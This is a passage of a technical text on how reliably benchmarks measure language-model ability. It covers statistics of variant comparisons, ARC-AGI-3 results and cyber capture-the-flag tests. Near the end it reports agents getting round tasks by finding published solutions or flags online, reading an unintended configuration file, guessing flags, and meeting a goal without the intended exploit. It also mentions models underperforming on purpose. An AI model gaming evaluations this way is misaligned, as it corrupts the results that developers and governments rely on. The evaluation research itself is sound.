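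Whatever the reason, scores on some tasks do predict scores on others. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, collected the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests. In its basic form, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

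1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*α*(*θ* − *δ*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *δ* is the question's difficulty and *α* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is 50%. When *α* is 1 and ability is 2 units above difficulty, it is 88%.

Krumdick and colleagues represented each model as having a general ability plus several narrower ones. They estimated question difficulties using 55 of the models, then predicted the results of the other ten. From a new model's answers to just 16 questions, they could predict its accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points. Using several abilities worked better than using one. These predictions relied on other models' results on the same tasks, so they don't show that anyone could predict scores on a completely new kind of test. They also don't separate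 a model's ability from its developer's effort, because a developer that trains its models for every kind of task would produce the same correlations.

The factors also depend on which tests are included. In Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026), ten of the 16 benchmarks were about safety, and the analysis found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety.

### Practicing a kind of question

Training a model on thousands of multiple-choice science questions will probably raise its score on a science benchmark that uses the same kind of question, even if none of the benchmark's own questions were in the training data. Researchers call this training on the test task.

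Such practice is hard to detect with the methods described so far. Searching the training data for copied or reworded test items would find nothing. New names, numbers and wording would not lower the model's score, because the variants are the kind of question it has practiced. But comparing it with a less practiced model would be misleading, since that model may know just as much science. For this reason, Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same benchmark can support different conclusions about systems with different training histories.

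One remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) trained a separate copy of each of 61 open-weight models on the training questions from each of 24 benchmarks, producing 1,464 trained models. They then ranked the models on each benchmark by their scores on its test questions. The table uses Kendall's tau to compare these rankings with the rankings of the models as released.

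| | As released | After equal training |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Agreement of NQ-Open (factual questions) with the rest | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between the two mathematics benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Variance captured by the first component | 70% | 86% |

A tau of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 24% of model pairs in opposite orders. At 0.76, this falls to 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

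The most relevant result here concerns two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA. With the models as released, the two agreed less with each other (0.55) than they did, on average, with tests of common sense (0.64), even though they test the same skill. After the models received equal training, the two agreed more with each other (0.84) than with the common-sense tests (0.72), though this is only one pair of benchmarks.

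The extra training could have created the agreement instead of revealing it. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured, before the extra training, how well the models predicted text written in 2025. For models with pretraining only, the ranking on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after the extra training, with an average tau of 0.78, so the differences between these models seem to have existed before it. For models that had already learned to follow instructions, the average tau was only 0.51.

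These results suggest that some apparent differences in ability between models come from how much they trained on similar tasks. They are weaker evidence that a single underlying ability explains the remaining differences. The main component rises with pretraining compute, but models that train on more text also see more material on every subject, so the component could reflect that greater exposure.

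The models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and many are old. Zhang and colleagues also left out six benchmarks where the training went wrong, for example because it failed to help more than a fifth of the models. Their method is hard to apply to closed models, because their developers often don't let outsiders train them. It also measures how good a model could become with more training, which may not interest someone who wants to use the model as it is.

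### When the ranking holds and the scores fall

A score such as "95% on benchmark X" can mean that one model is better than another, or that the model has a certain capability. Paul, in *Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities*, argues that these two claims need different evidence. A ranking only needs the test to give consistent results, while a claim about capability also needs success on other tests. Paul predicts that rankings will hold when problems are changed but keep their structure, and that scores will drop sharply when the structure changes.

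In Paul's data, rankings within groups of models had a rank correlation (tau) above 0.9 across 264,761 paraphrased questions. Scores were much lower on successor tests with a new structure, falling from 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified to 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro, and from 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 to 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3. The ranking was the same on both SWE-bench tests.

But designers usually make a successor benchmark harder, so even a model with general competence can be expected to score lower on it. OpenAI also estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, which could account for much of the first drop. The second drop is far too large to explain that way.

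### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format with harder rules. People take about 30 seconds on a puzzle from the first test and about 300 seconds on one from the second.

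ARC-AGI's designers tried to prevent memorization by keeping the official test puzzles private and making each one different. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, believes that developers' models got around these precautions, whether or not the developers intended it. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the private puzzles resembled the public ones, so a developer could have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions by program and train on the successful reasoning. As evidence, the paper reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta when given only grids of numbers. ARC-AGI uses these colors for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colors nor the test. This shows that the model was familiar with ARC-AGI data, but not how much its score depended on that familiarity.

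Success on these puzzles doesn't require broad ability. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, fewer than the smallest version of GPT-2, was trained from scratch and scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2.

ARC-AGI-3 changed the task altogether. The solver plays a series of short games on a 64 × 64 grid with no instructions or stated goal, so it has to find out what each move does and what counts as winning. The 25 public games are easier than the 110 private ones and share few of their mechanics, so practice on the public games should help less.

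The score depends on how many moves the model needs compared with people. If people need *h* moves to finish a level and the model needs *a*, the model gets (*h*/*a*)² for that level, or slightly more than 1 if it needs fewer moves than they do. A model that needs twice as many moves as people gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count more, so in a game with five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score. A model that finished the first level of every game in three times the human number of moves, and then got stuck, would score about 0.7%.

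At the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. ARC Prize (2026) contrasted these results with a human score of 100% and described the gap as one between following instructions and genuinely exploring, learning and adapting. The 100% reflects how the games were selected, since the foundation had ten people try each game and kept it if at least two finished every level. OpenAI later estimated from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

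### Eight months later

The scores rose quickly. The adapted setup in the table keeps a model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes old moves when the record gets too long. In the standard setup, the model can carry forward only the notes it writes for itself.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
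| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The November scores come from Faisal, who puts Claude Fable 5.2 ahead on the standard setup with 81.2%. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer moves than AI even after models learned to finish the games, but GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels in the adapted setup.

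These scores also allow a check on Paul's argument. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 19 entries with scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Leaving out one tie, 148 of the 170 possible pairs are in the same order on both tests, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.74. ARC-AGI-2 scores therefore predicted fairly well which model would do better on ARC-AGI-3, even though the structure had changed, but they predicted poorly how well a model would do. For example, GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3% and 97.5%.

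Part of that difference is due to the setup. The 97.5% is an adapted score, and Gemini 4 Argon got 49.8% on the standard setup. The 7.8% is a standard score, so the list compares the models under different conditions.

### Reading a first low score

GPT-6.2 Astra's later success doesn't show that the March models already had the skill, because Astra is a different model. To find out whether a low score understated a model's ability, testers have to retest the same model under different conditions. Several teams have done something close to this.

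The foundation had analyzed 160 runs by two models that scored below 1%, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported the results as flaws in the models' reasoning. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), a team at OpenAI describes similar behavior in GPT-5.6 Sol but traces much of it to the setup. The official software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, and eventually its oldest moves, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized the old moves, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

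Chollet accepted this kind of change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he considers settings fair if they are available to every customer and weren't developed for the test. He rejects software built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format.

The distinction matters because purpose-built software can raise the score much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 95.35% on the public games, with no change to its parameters. The model must have been able to do each step, but people supplied the overall strategy, and deciding how to approach an unfamiliar game is a large part of what the test is meant to measure.

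This kind of help may not carry over, even between games. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build such software for three public games and then tried it on the rest. The software raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but the score stayed at 0% in another game.

The foundation concluded from the successes that models had no trouble perceiving the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It converted five public games into text versions that are close to isomorphic with the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% at the launch, needed a median of 24 steps to beat a level, compared with 23 for people. The result is only suggestive, because the games came from the easier public set, some runs used extra software, and the step count excludes levels the model never beat.

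These models' low scores reflected the test conditions as well as any missing skill. But the setup can't explain the whole rise, because later models also played better under the same kind of restriction. Scores on the standard setup rose from below 1% to 70.3% in eight months.

It is harder to tell whether the models gained a general ability to explore or became good at this type of game. The private games make memorization unlikely, but developers could have trained models on thousands of invented games in the same style, as the ARC Prize Foundation suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. The foundation itself doesn't regard GPT-6 Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more open-ended. Better evidence would come from unfamiliar tasks unlike grid games, ideally ones that appeared after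 the model finished training. If models that had improved on ARC-AGI-3 also did much better on those tasks, practice with grid games would be an unlikely explanation.

### Comparing benchmarks and comparing items

Failure on a second benchmark can reveal test-specific competence that item variants miss, such as skill gained by practicing one kind of arithmetic word problem. Inferring general competence from success on both benchmarks is less safe, since the developer may have trained the model for both.

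When scores on two benchmarks diverge, the tester learns little about why. The move from ARC-AGI-2 to ARC-AGI-3, for example, added exploration, unstated goals, a long record of moves and a penalty for wasted moves, all at once. Testers had to run further experiments, changing the memory settings or the presentation, to find out which of these mattered.

Comparisons between benchmarks are also less precise than comparisons between matched variants. Krumdick and colleagues' predictions from 16 questions had an average error of nearly 7 points, while Kutakh's 1,000 matched pairs of arithmetic problems were enough to detect a gap of 1.3 points. Many of the variant gaps in earlier sections would be too small to detect with an error of 7 points.

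The two methods work well in sequence. In the invented table, model 4's surplus on test C shows where to look, and variants of test C's questions can then narrow down the cause. If new numbers remove the surplus, and are no harder for the other models, memory is the likely explanation. If a new layout removes it, the model had probably practiced the format. If the surplus remains after every change, the model may have a real strength that tests A and B don't measure, or it may have practiced this kind of question so thoroughly that only another new test would show the difference.

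## How many items and variants a comparison needs

Variants can help explain a suspicious score only if there are enough of them. Suppose a tester gives a model 100 base items and one variant of each. The model solves both versions of 84 items, only the base version of 6, only the variant of 3, and neither of 7. It scores 90% on the base items and 87% on the variants, a variant gap of 3 points.

### The standard error of a gap

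The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value by chance. To calculate it, the tester gives each pair a difference *d*: 1 if the model solved only the original, −1 if it solved only the variant, and 0 otherwise. The gap is the average of these differences, and its standard error is √(Var(*d*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of pairs. Here the variance is 0.09, so the standard error is √(0.09/100), or 3 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from −2.9 to 8.9 points.

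*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this calculation for comparing two models on the same questions, and it works equally well for comparing one model on two versions. If the tester treated the 90% and the 87% as results from unrelated sets of questions, the standard error would be 4.5 points. Pairing reduces it because an item that is hard in one version is usually hard in the other.

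McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. If the true gap is zero, each of the nine disagreements is equally likely to go either way, and nine coin flips split at least as unevenly as 6 to 3 about half the time (*p* = 0.51). This exact calculation is safer for small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the usual formulas tend to give error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred items. The software described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) uses the exact version of McNemar's test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements.

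All of this treats the items as a random sample from a larger set of similar ones. NIST, the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the items in a benchmark from its accuracy on all items like them. An estimate of the first varies by chance only because the model may answer the same item differently on another run. General competence concerns the second, and an estimate of that also varies with which items were chosen.

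### The smallest gap a test can find

An observed gap is significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true gap of that size would produce a significant result only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. For a comparison to have 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result, the true gap must be at least 2.80 standard errors (1.96 + 0.84). With 100 pairs and 9% disagreement, the standard error is 3 points, so this minimum detectable effect is 8.4 points.

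The same formula gives the number of pairs needed to detect a gap *δ*:

*n* = 2.80² × Var(*d*)/*δ*²

Detecting a 3-point gap requires 7.85 × 0.09/0.03², or about 780 pairs. Under slightly different assumptions, Miller gets 969 questions for a 3-point difference between two models, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000.

The variance is close to the share of pairs on which the two results disagree, so this share matters as much as the number of pairs. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, calculates that it takes about 30 disagreements to detect a 3-to-1 split reliably. If the results disagree on 9% of pairs, a tester would need about 330 pairs.

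Tests of AI agents are usually much smaller, because each task takes a long time to build and run. Suppose an agent attempts 40 tasks and a variant of each, and the results disagree on eight of the 40 pairs (20%). The minimum detectable effect is 2.80 × √(0.20/40), or about 20 points. That is also the largest gap possible with 20% disagreement, so the test can reliably detect a gap only if every disagreement favors the original. A split of 7 to 1 would not be significant (*p* = 0.07).

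*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that a test can still detect effects below the minimum, though it misses them more often than it finds them. When a small test does find one, the estimate is probably too large, since only an unusually large estimate could have reached significance.

Standard power calculators can return a figure that is too low for a paired comparison. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives the example of two models that score 65% and 60%, with a correlation of 0.3 between their results. Detecting the difference takes 1,028 shared questions, but three of the five formulas and programs Kotawala compared return 736 because they account for the variance in only one model's results. Multiplying this by 1 − 0.3 to allow for pairing gives 515, about half the number needed.

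### Why new versions cannot replace new items

Templates make it easy to produce new versions of an item, but these versions are not independent evidence, because a model that misreads the story they share may fail them all.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, found that a small math model's results on two versions of the same GSM-Symbolic template had a correlation, *ρ*, of about 0.74. With *V* versions of each template, the variance of the average score is roughly 1 + (*V* − 1)*ρ* times what it would be for the same number of unrelated questions. With ten versions of each of ten templates, the variance is about 7.7 times as large, so the 100 questions estimate the average score about as precisely as 13 unrelated ones would. Using a million versions of each of the ten templates would raise that equivalent only to about 13.5.

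In Qiu's repeated draws of 100 questions, the score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every question came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates. The difference is larger than the formula predicts because each draw of 100 templates included much of the available pool, which made those scores unusually stable.

These figures are for accuracy. In a variant gap, part of the variance comes from which version of an item the program generated and from chance in answering it. Using more versions of each item reduces only that part. Suppose it is half of the 0.09 variance in the first example. With *V* versions of each of the 100 items, the standard error is √((0.045 + 0.045/*V*)/100). Ten versions per item reduce the standard error from 3.0 percentage points to 2.2, and adding more cannot reduce it below 2.1. Using 200 items with one version each would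 also give 2.1.

To avoid overstating the evidence, the tester can average the results for each item and then treat the item as a single observation. Miller gives a more general formula for related questions, which researchers call clusters:

SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ<sub>clusters</sub> (Σ<sub>questions</sub> (*d* − *d̄*))²)

Here *n* is the total number of questions and *d̄* is the average difference. If the differences within a cluster tend to go the same way, they add up before the squaring and make the standard error larger. On MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems in ten languages, a version of this formula for single scores raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, as if the test had about 700 independent questions instead of 2,500.

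The correction could also change how we read Kutakh's result, a gap of 1.3 points over 1,000 pairs from at most 100 base items. If each item supplied ten pairs whose differences had a correlation of only 0.1, the 95% confidence interval would widen from 0.4–2.2 points to about 0.0–2.6.

Cluster corrections work poorly when there are few clusters. Qiu tested the common method of resampling whole templates and found that, with ten templates, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time. Estimating the correlation beforehand from other templates worked better. The problem is milder in agent tests. On SWE-bench Verified, 40 tasks from two software projects gave about as precise a score as 26 tasks chosen at random.

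### Running the same question again

Repeated runs are cheaper than new items, but studies disagree about how much they help. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the typical model and 23% at most.

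*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found larger benefits when comparing pairs of models on the same questions. On HumanEval's 164 questions, averaging over many answers cut the difference needed for significance from about 8 points to between 2 and 4.

The results are compatible because they concern different quantities. Most of the variance in a single model's score comes from some problems being harder than others. Pairing removes much of that variance, so randomness in the answers makes up a larger share of what remains. Zhou and colleagues also used a low temperature, which makes answers more consistent. A variant gap is a paired comparison, so repeated runs should help more than their figures suggest. They may help less than in Wang's comparisons, because running a question again doesn't correct for one version having harder numbers than the other.

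A tester should not count repeated runs of a question as separate questions. When Zhou and colleagues pooled all five runs, their confidence intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems.

### Showing that a gap is small

The 3-point gap in the first example was not significant, but its confidence interval reached 8.9 points, so we cannot conclude that the model does equally well on both versions.

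To support a claim of equality, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester decides in advance on a margin, the largest gap that would be unimportant, and then runs two one-sided tests, one to rule out a gap above the margin and one to rule out a gap below minus the margin. Both tests succeed when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between these two limits. In the example this interval runs from −1.9 to 7.9 points, so the data cannot establish equivalence within 5 points.

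Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, audited 16 claims that a compressed model performs as well as the original and found that none had a margin set in advance. Singh also gives a formula for the number of items, but it underestimates how many are needed. For a 2-point margin and 17.7% disagreement, it gives 2,730 items for 80% power, which would be right if only one of the two tests had to succeed. Both must succeed, and when the true difference is zero, the chance of that with 2,730 items is 60%. Raising it to 80% takes about 3,800 items.

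If results disagree on 9% of pairs, a variant test needs about 860 pairs to show that the gap is within 3 points when the true gap is zero. It needs about 1,400 pairs when the true gap is 1 point, because 1 point is closer to the 3-point margin.

A gap can be both statistically significant and within the margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared Korean and English versions of puzzles, with 900 pairs per model and a margin of 10 points. Four models did significantly better in one language, but by at most 4.8 points, so the versions still counted as equivalent. A 10-point margin would be too wide for many variant tests, since few of the gaps in earlier sections were that large.

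Equal averages can also hide many changes in individual answers. Singh compared two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 GSM8K problems. Their scores differed by only 0.6 points, but they disagreed on 17.7% of the problems. A tester should therefore report the score gap along with how many pairs had only the original answered correctly and how many had only the variant answered correctly.

### High scores and many models

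Gaps are harder to detect when a model's score is close to perfect. By the formula given earlier, *m*(1 − *s*), a model that has memorized half the test has a gap of 25 points if it can work out 50% of the problems, and a tester needs about 55 pairs to detect it. If the model can work out 98%, the gap is 1 point and the tester needs about 2,300 pairs. (Both pair counts assume that the model's successes on the two versions of an unmemorized problem are independent.) Using harder items is usually better than adding thousands of easy ones.

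The same formula can help a tester choose a margin. For a model that can work out 90% of the problems, a gap of 3 points would mean it had memorized 30% of the test. A tester who wants to rule out that much memorization needs a margin below 3 points.

Testing many models creates the opposite risk of finding gaps that don't exist. With 25 models and no true gaps, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 72% if the results are independent. The simplest correction requires each *p*-value to be below 0.05/25, or 0.002, which nearly doubles the number of pairs needed for 80% power. Holm's method, which is slightly less strict, compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/25, the next with 0.05/24, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold.

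Chandrahas applied Holm's method to a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU. Even with 14,042 questions, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Results for individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas could not use a paired test, which would probably have found more of the gaps significant.

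Combining results across models can reveal a shared drop that no single model shows clearly, but related models are not independent evidence. The ICLR Blogposts reanalysis of GSM-Symbolic therefore tested groups of seven models instead of all 25.

### Dividing the variance among models, items and prompts

A tester samples the prompt as well as the items, choosing one out of many possible prompts. Zhang and colleagues saw one model's variant gap change from −3.1 to 6.4 points with a different prompt, and using more items would not have removed that difference.

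Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, divides the variance in scores among its sources. A researcher tests every model on every item with every prompt, then estimates how much of the variance comes from models, items, prompts and their interactions. A prompt that lowers every model's score by 5 points doesn't change the ranking, but an interaction between model and prompt, where the prompt helps some models and hurts others, can.

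The generalizability coefficient measures how far differences in the averaged scores reflect lasting differences between models:

*M* / (*M* + *P*/*k* + *I*/*n* + *E*/(*kn*))

*M* is the variance between models, *P* is the variance from the interaction between models and prompts, *I* is the variance from the interaction between models and items, and *E* is the remaining variance. There are *k* prompts and *n* sets of items. Adding items shrinks the last two terms but not *P*/*k*.

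*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) applied the theory to probes for evaluation awareness. Each probe is a model's average activations on prompts that announce a test minus its average activations on prompts that describe ordinary use. Its score measures how well it separates other test prompts from real requests. Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, paired them in all 36 ways around identical tasks, and built a probe from each pair for four Qwen2.5 models.

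Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one pair of descriptions and one set of items, the coefficient was 0.018. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited descriptions would raise it to 0.54. Whether larger models appeared more aware of tests also depended on the choice of descriptions. The correlation between score and model size was positive for 21 of the 36 combinations and negative for 15.

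The exact percentage means little beyond these four models, which have between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. Even if a researcher knew the four models' true scores, a 95% interval for the variance in the wider population of models would run from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. A small share could also mean that the four models are alike because they come from one family. When Noël repeated the experiment, the model's share was 3.2% for six Qwen3 models and 13.1% for four OLMo-2 models. In both families, the interaction between prompts and models was still larger than the interaction between items and models, which makes this finding better supported than any of the percentages.

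Other studies with few models have the same problem. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) estimated a coefficient of 0.25 from five models, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, so the measure could be anything from useless to very good.

Noël's results also do not show that prompts matter this much for ordinary accuracy. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in an average MMLU score to items and 2.7% to the prompt terms. The best plan in that study was to use every available item before adding prompts. With a large budget, this roughly halved the error compared with using a single prompt.

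### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose a tester can collect 2,000 model answers. As before, 0.045 of the variance comes from the choice of version and chance in answering it. Suppose another 0.025 comes from chance in answering the original, and 0.02 from real differences in how much the change affects each item. These figures are invented to illustrate the trade-offs in dividing up those answers.

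| Base items | Runs of each original | New versions of each item | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 points |
| 200 | 5 | 5 | 3.7 points |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 4.6 points |
| 20 | 50 | 50 | 9.2 points |

When more items are readily available, using as many as possible is best. But a tester who has only 100 items can reduce the minimum detectable effect from 8.4 points to 4.6 by using ten variants of each item and running each original ten times.

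Someone has to write and check each item, so an item can cost more than an answer. Zhou and colleagues derive the best number of runs for this case, and their formula extends to versions. If an item costs as much as *c* answers, the best number of versions is √(*c* × 0.045/0.02), and the best number of runs of the original is √(*c* × 0.025/0.02). For *c* = 10, this gives about five versions and three or four runs of the original.

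A tester could plan the whole comparison as follows:

1. Decide on the smallest gap that would matter and, for a claim of equality, the margin.
2. Run a pilot on a few dozen items, with two or three versions of each, two or three runs of each version, and several prompts. This gives rough estimates of the variances.
3. Calculate the number of items for the number of models in the study. If the budget can't cover it, look for a larger effect or report only an interval.
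4. Spend on new items first, then use the formulas above to choose versions and runs.
5. If the pilot shows that the gap depends on the prompt, divide the items among several prompts, and use the same prompt for an item and its variants.
6. Average the results for each item before calculating the standard error.

The pilot will estimate the variances imprecisely, but small mistakes in the split widen the interval only slightly. In Zhou and colleagues' data, if problems cost ten times as much as assumed, five runs gave an interval 1.3% wider than the ideal number of runs would have. If problems cost a tenth as much, the interval was 9% wider.

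## Variants in tests of dangerous capabilities

Tests of dangerous capabilities measure whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Testers can be less sure here than when comparing arithmetic problems with their variants that they can get more problems and that the model is trying to solve them. Mistakes also matter more, because developers and governments use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs.

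### When a remembered answer is dangerous

A model that has only memorized how to do something dangerous can still help people do it. For example, a model might be able to explain how to exploit a known software flaw because its training data described it. Attackers could use that explanation against any computer whose owner hasn't installed the fix, whereas a memorized answer to the duck problem is no use to anyone with a different problem. If the model fails on variants with unpublished flaws, it probably can't find new flaws by itself, but it is just as dangerous to people who haven't fixed the old one.

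Other memorized content is harmless, such as the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice test. Testers therefore have to check what the model memorized and whether a malicious user could easily have found it elsewhere. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of CSIS, a Washington think tank, recommends measuring the risk a model adds beyond that of the tools a particular person or group already has.

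One of the two possible errors is also worse than the other. A developer that wrongly treats a model as dangerous adds unnecessary safeguards, while one that wrongly treats it as safe could contribute to a disaster. If the second error is *K* times as bad as the first, the developer should add safeguards whenever the probability of danger is above 1/(1 + *K*), or about 5% when *K* is 20. At that threshold, even if a variant gap lowered the tester's estimate of the probability from 60% to 20%, the developer should still add safeguards.

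A gap between scores on the two versions of a task is evidence of test-specific competence only if the four conditions given earlier hold and the model tries equally hard on both. Testers of ordinary skills rarely have to worry about unequal effort.

| Condition | What makes it harder to meet |
|---|---|
| Same skill | Disguising a program can add the task of removing the disguise |
| Equal difficulty | Longer code uses up more of the model's budget |
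| Variants not seen before | Agents with web access can look up solutions |
| Gap larger than chance | Tasks are few and expensive, so only very large gaps are detectable |
| Equal effort | The model may refuse, or do badly on purpose |

### Sixteen hacking exercises in 24 versions

In a capture-the-flag exercise, the solver must exploit a deliberate weakness in a program or system to find a secret string, the flag. Many of these exercises come from public competitions, so their solutions may be in the training data. *Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still succeed when the code looks different.

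Evolve-CTF is a tool that rewrites a Python exercise without changing what the program does, then runs the supplied solution to confirm that it still works. The study used 24 versions of each of 16 exercises, including the original. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted every version five times. Four of them repeated the attempts with more reasoning, which made little difference. In total, the 13 configurations made 24,960 attempts.

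| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| New names for variables, functions and classes | 97.3% |
| Added comments | 97.0% |
| Added conditional statements | 95.1% |
| Added functions | 94.3% |
| Added loops | 88.5% |
| All four additions, with less of each | 64.0% |
| New names and all four additions | 55.7% |
| Heavy obfuscation | 28.4% |

Renaming is the closest of these to an ordinary isomorphic variant, and it hardly affected the models. This is good evidence that their success did not depend on familiar names, but weaker evidence that they had not memorized the exercises, because they could solve nearly all of them without memorization. By the formula *m*(1 − *s*), a gap of 0.7 points would be consistent with the models having memorized about a quarter of the exercises.

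Heavy obfuscation also encrypts the program's text strings and compresses the file. The model has to notice and undo this before it can read the code, which the original exercise does not require. The drop to 28.4% is therefore poor evidence of test-specific competence. It is some evidence against memorized flags, since a rewrite that preserves the program's behavior should also preserve its flag, and a model that knew the flag could have submitted it without reading the code.

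The average includes three exercises, out of 16, that only require running a supplied file. This works however the code is written, and the models had no trouble with these exercises in any version. Assuming they solved all three every time, their success rate on the other 13 was about 12% with heavy obfuscation and 56% with all four additions.

### Failing and running out of tokens

Of the failures, 97.9% came from reaching the limit of 200,000 tokens per attempt, 1.1% from submitting three wrong flags, and the rest from reaching a limit on messages. The models made nearly twice as many tool calls on the version with all four additions as on the originals (8,776 against 4,440), often to search for the few lines of code that mattered.

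Sometimes a small error led a model to run out of tokens. In one attempt at an obfuscated exercise, DeepSeek V3.2 made a syntax error in a script to decompress the code. It tried several other approaches before it got the script right, and by then it had too few tokens left to finish. In another attempt at the same exercise, the decompression worked and the model solved the rest fairly easily.

The 28.4% is therefore the success rate within a 200,000-token budget, and a determined attacker could pay for more. *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, treats that model's scores as a lower bound because they kept improving as the token limit rose. Honarvar and colleagues decided that a larger budget would cost too much, but they could have used their existing records to calculate the success rate at 50,000, 100,000 and 150,000 tokens. If the rate was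 still rising at 200,000, a higher limit would probably have narrowed the gap.

The choice of exercises also limits the result. Honarvar and colleagues started with the 21 of 38 Python exercises in Cybench and Intercode that earlier models could reliably solve, then dropped five for technical reasons. This was reasonable, because making an unsolved exercise harder would reveal little. The models solved 98.0% of the originals in new attempts, so the earlier successes were not luck. But only two of the remaining 16 exercises came from Cybench, the harder of the two collections. Remembering an exercise raises a score most when the model could not otherwise solve it, and the selection left out most exercises of that kind.

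A repeat with newer models could use harder exercises. In Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, says that public cyber benchmarks were "totally saturated" by late 2025. Armadin had combined models with extra training and human expertise.

### Agents that look up the solution

An agent can solve even a newly written variant by finding its solution during the test. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, used a language model to search the records of its past tests for attempts like this, then checked the successful ones by hand. On Cybench's 40 exercises, it found three cases in which GPT-5 succeeded by finding a published solution or flag online, and one in which o3 did. Agents had also found a solution in a configuration file that CAISI had not meant them to see.

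Finding a published solution online differs from training-data contamination because it can happen even if the exercise is newer than the model. Renaming the code would not prevent it, since the task description would still lead an agent to the same web page. A new flag would stop an agent from copying the old one, but not from following the published method.

The search tool may have missed some cases. Attempts to get around the task were much more common than successes. For example, every model tried to guess the flag on at least one Cybench exercise, and none succeeded. In a different test, several models caused the required effect on a server without exploiting the flaw the task was about. They showed some ability to disrupt a server, but not the ability the test was meant to measure.

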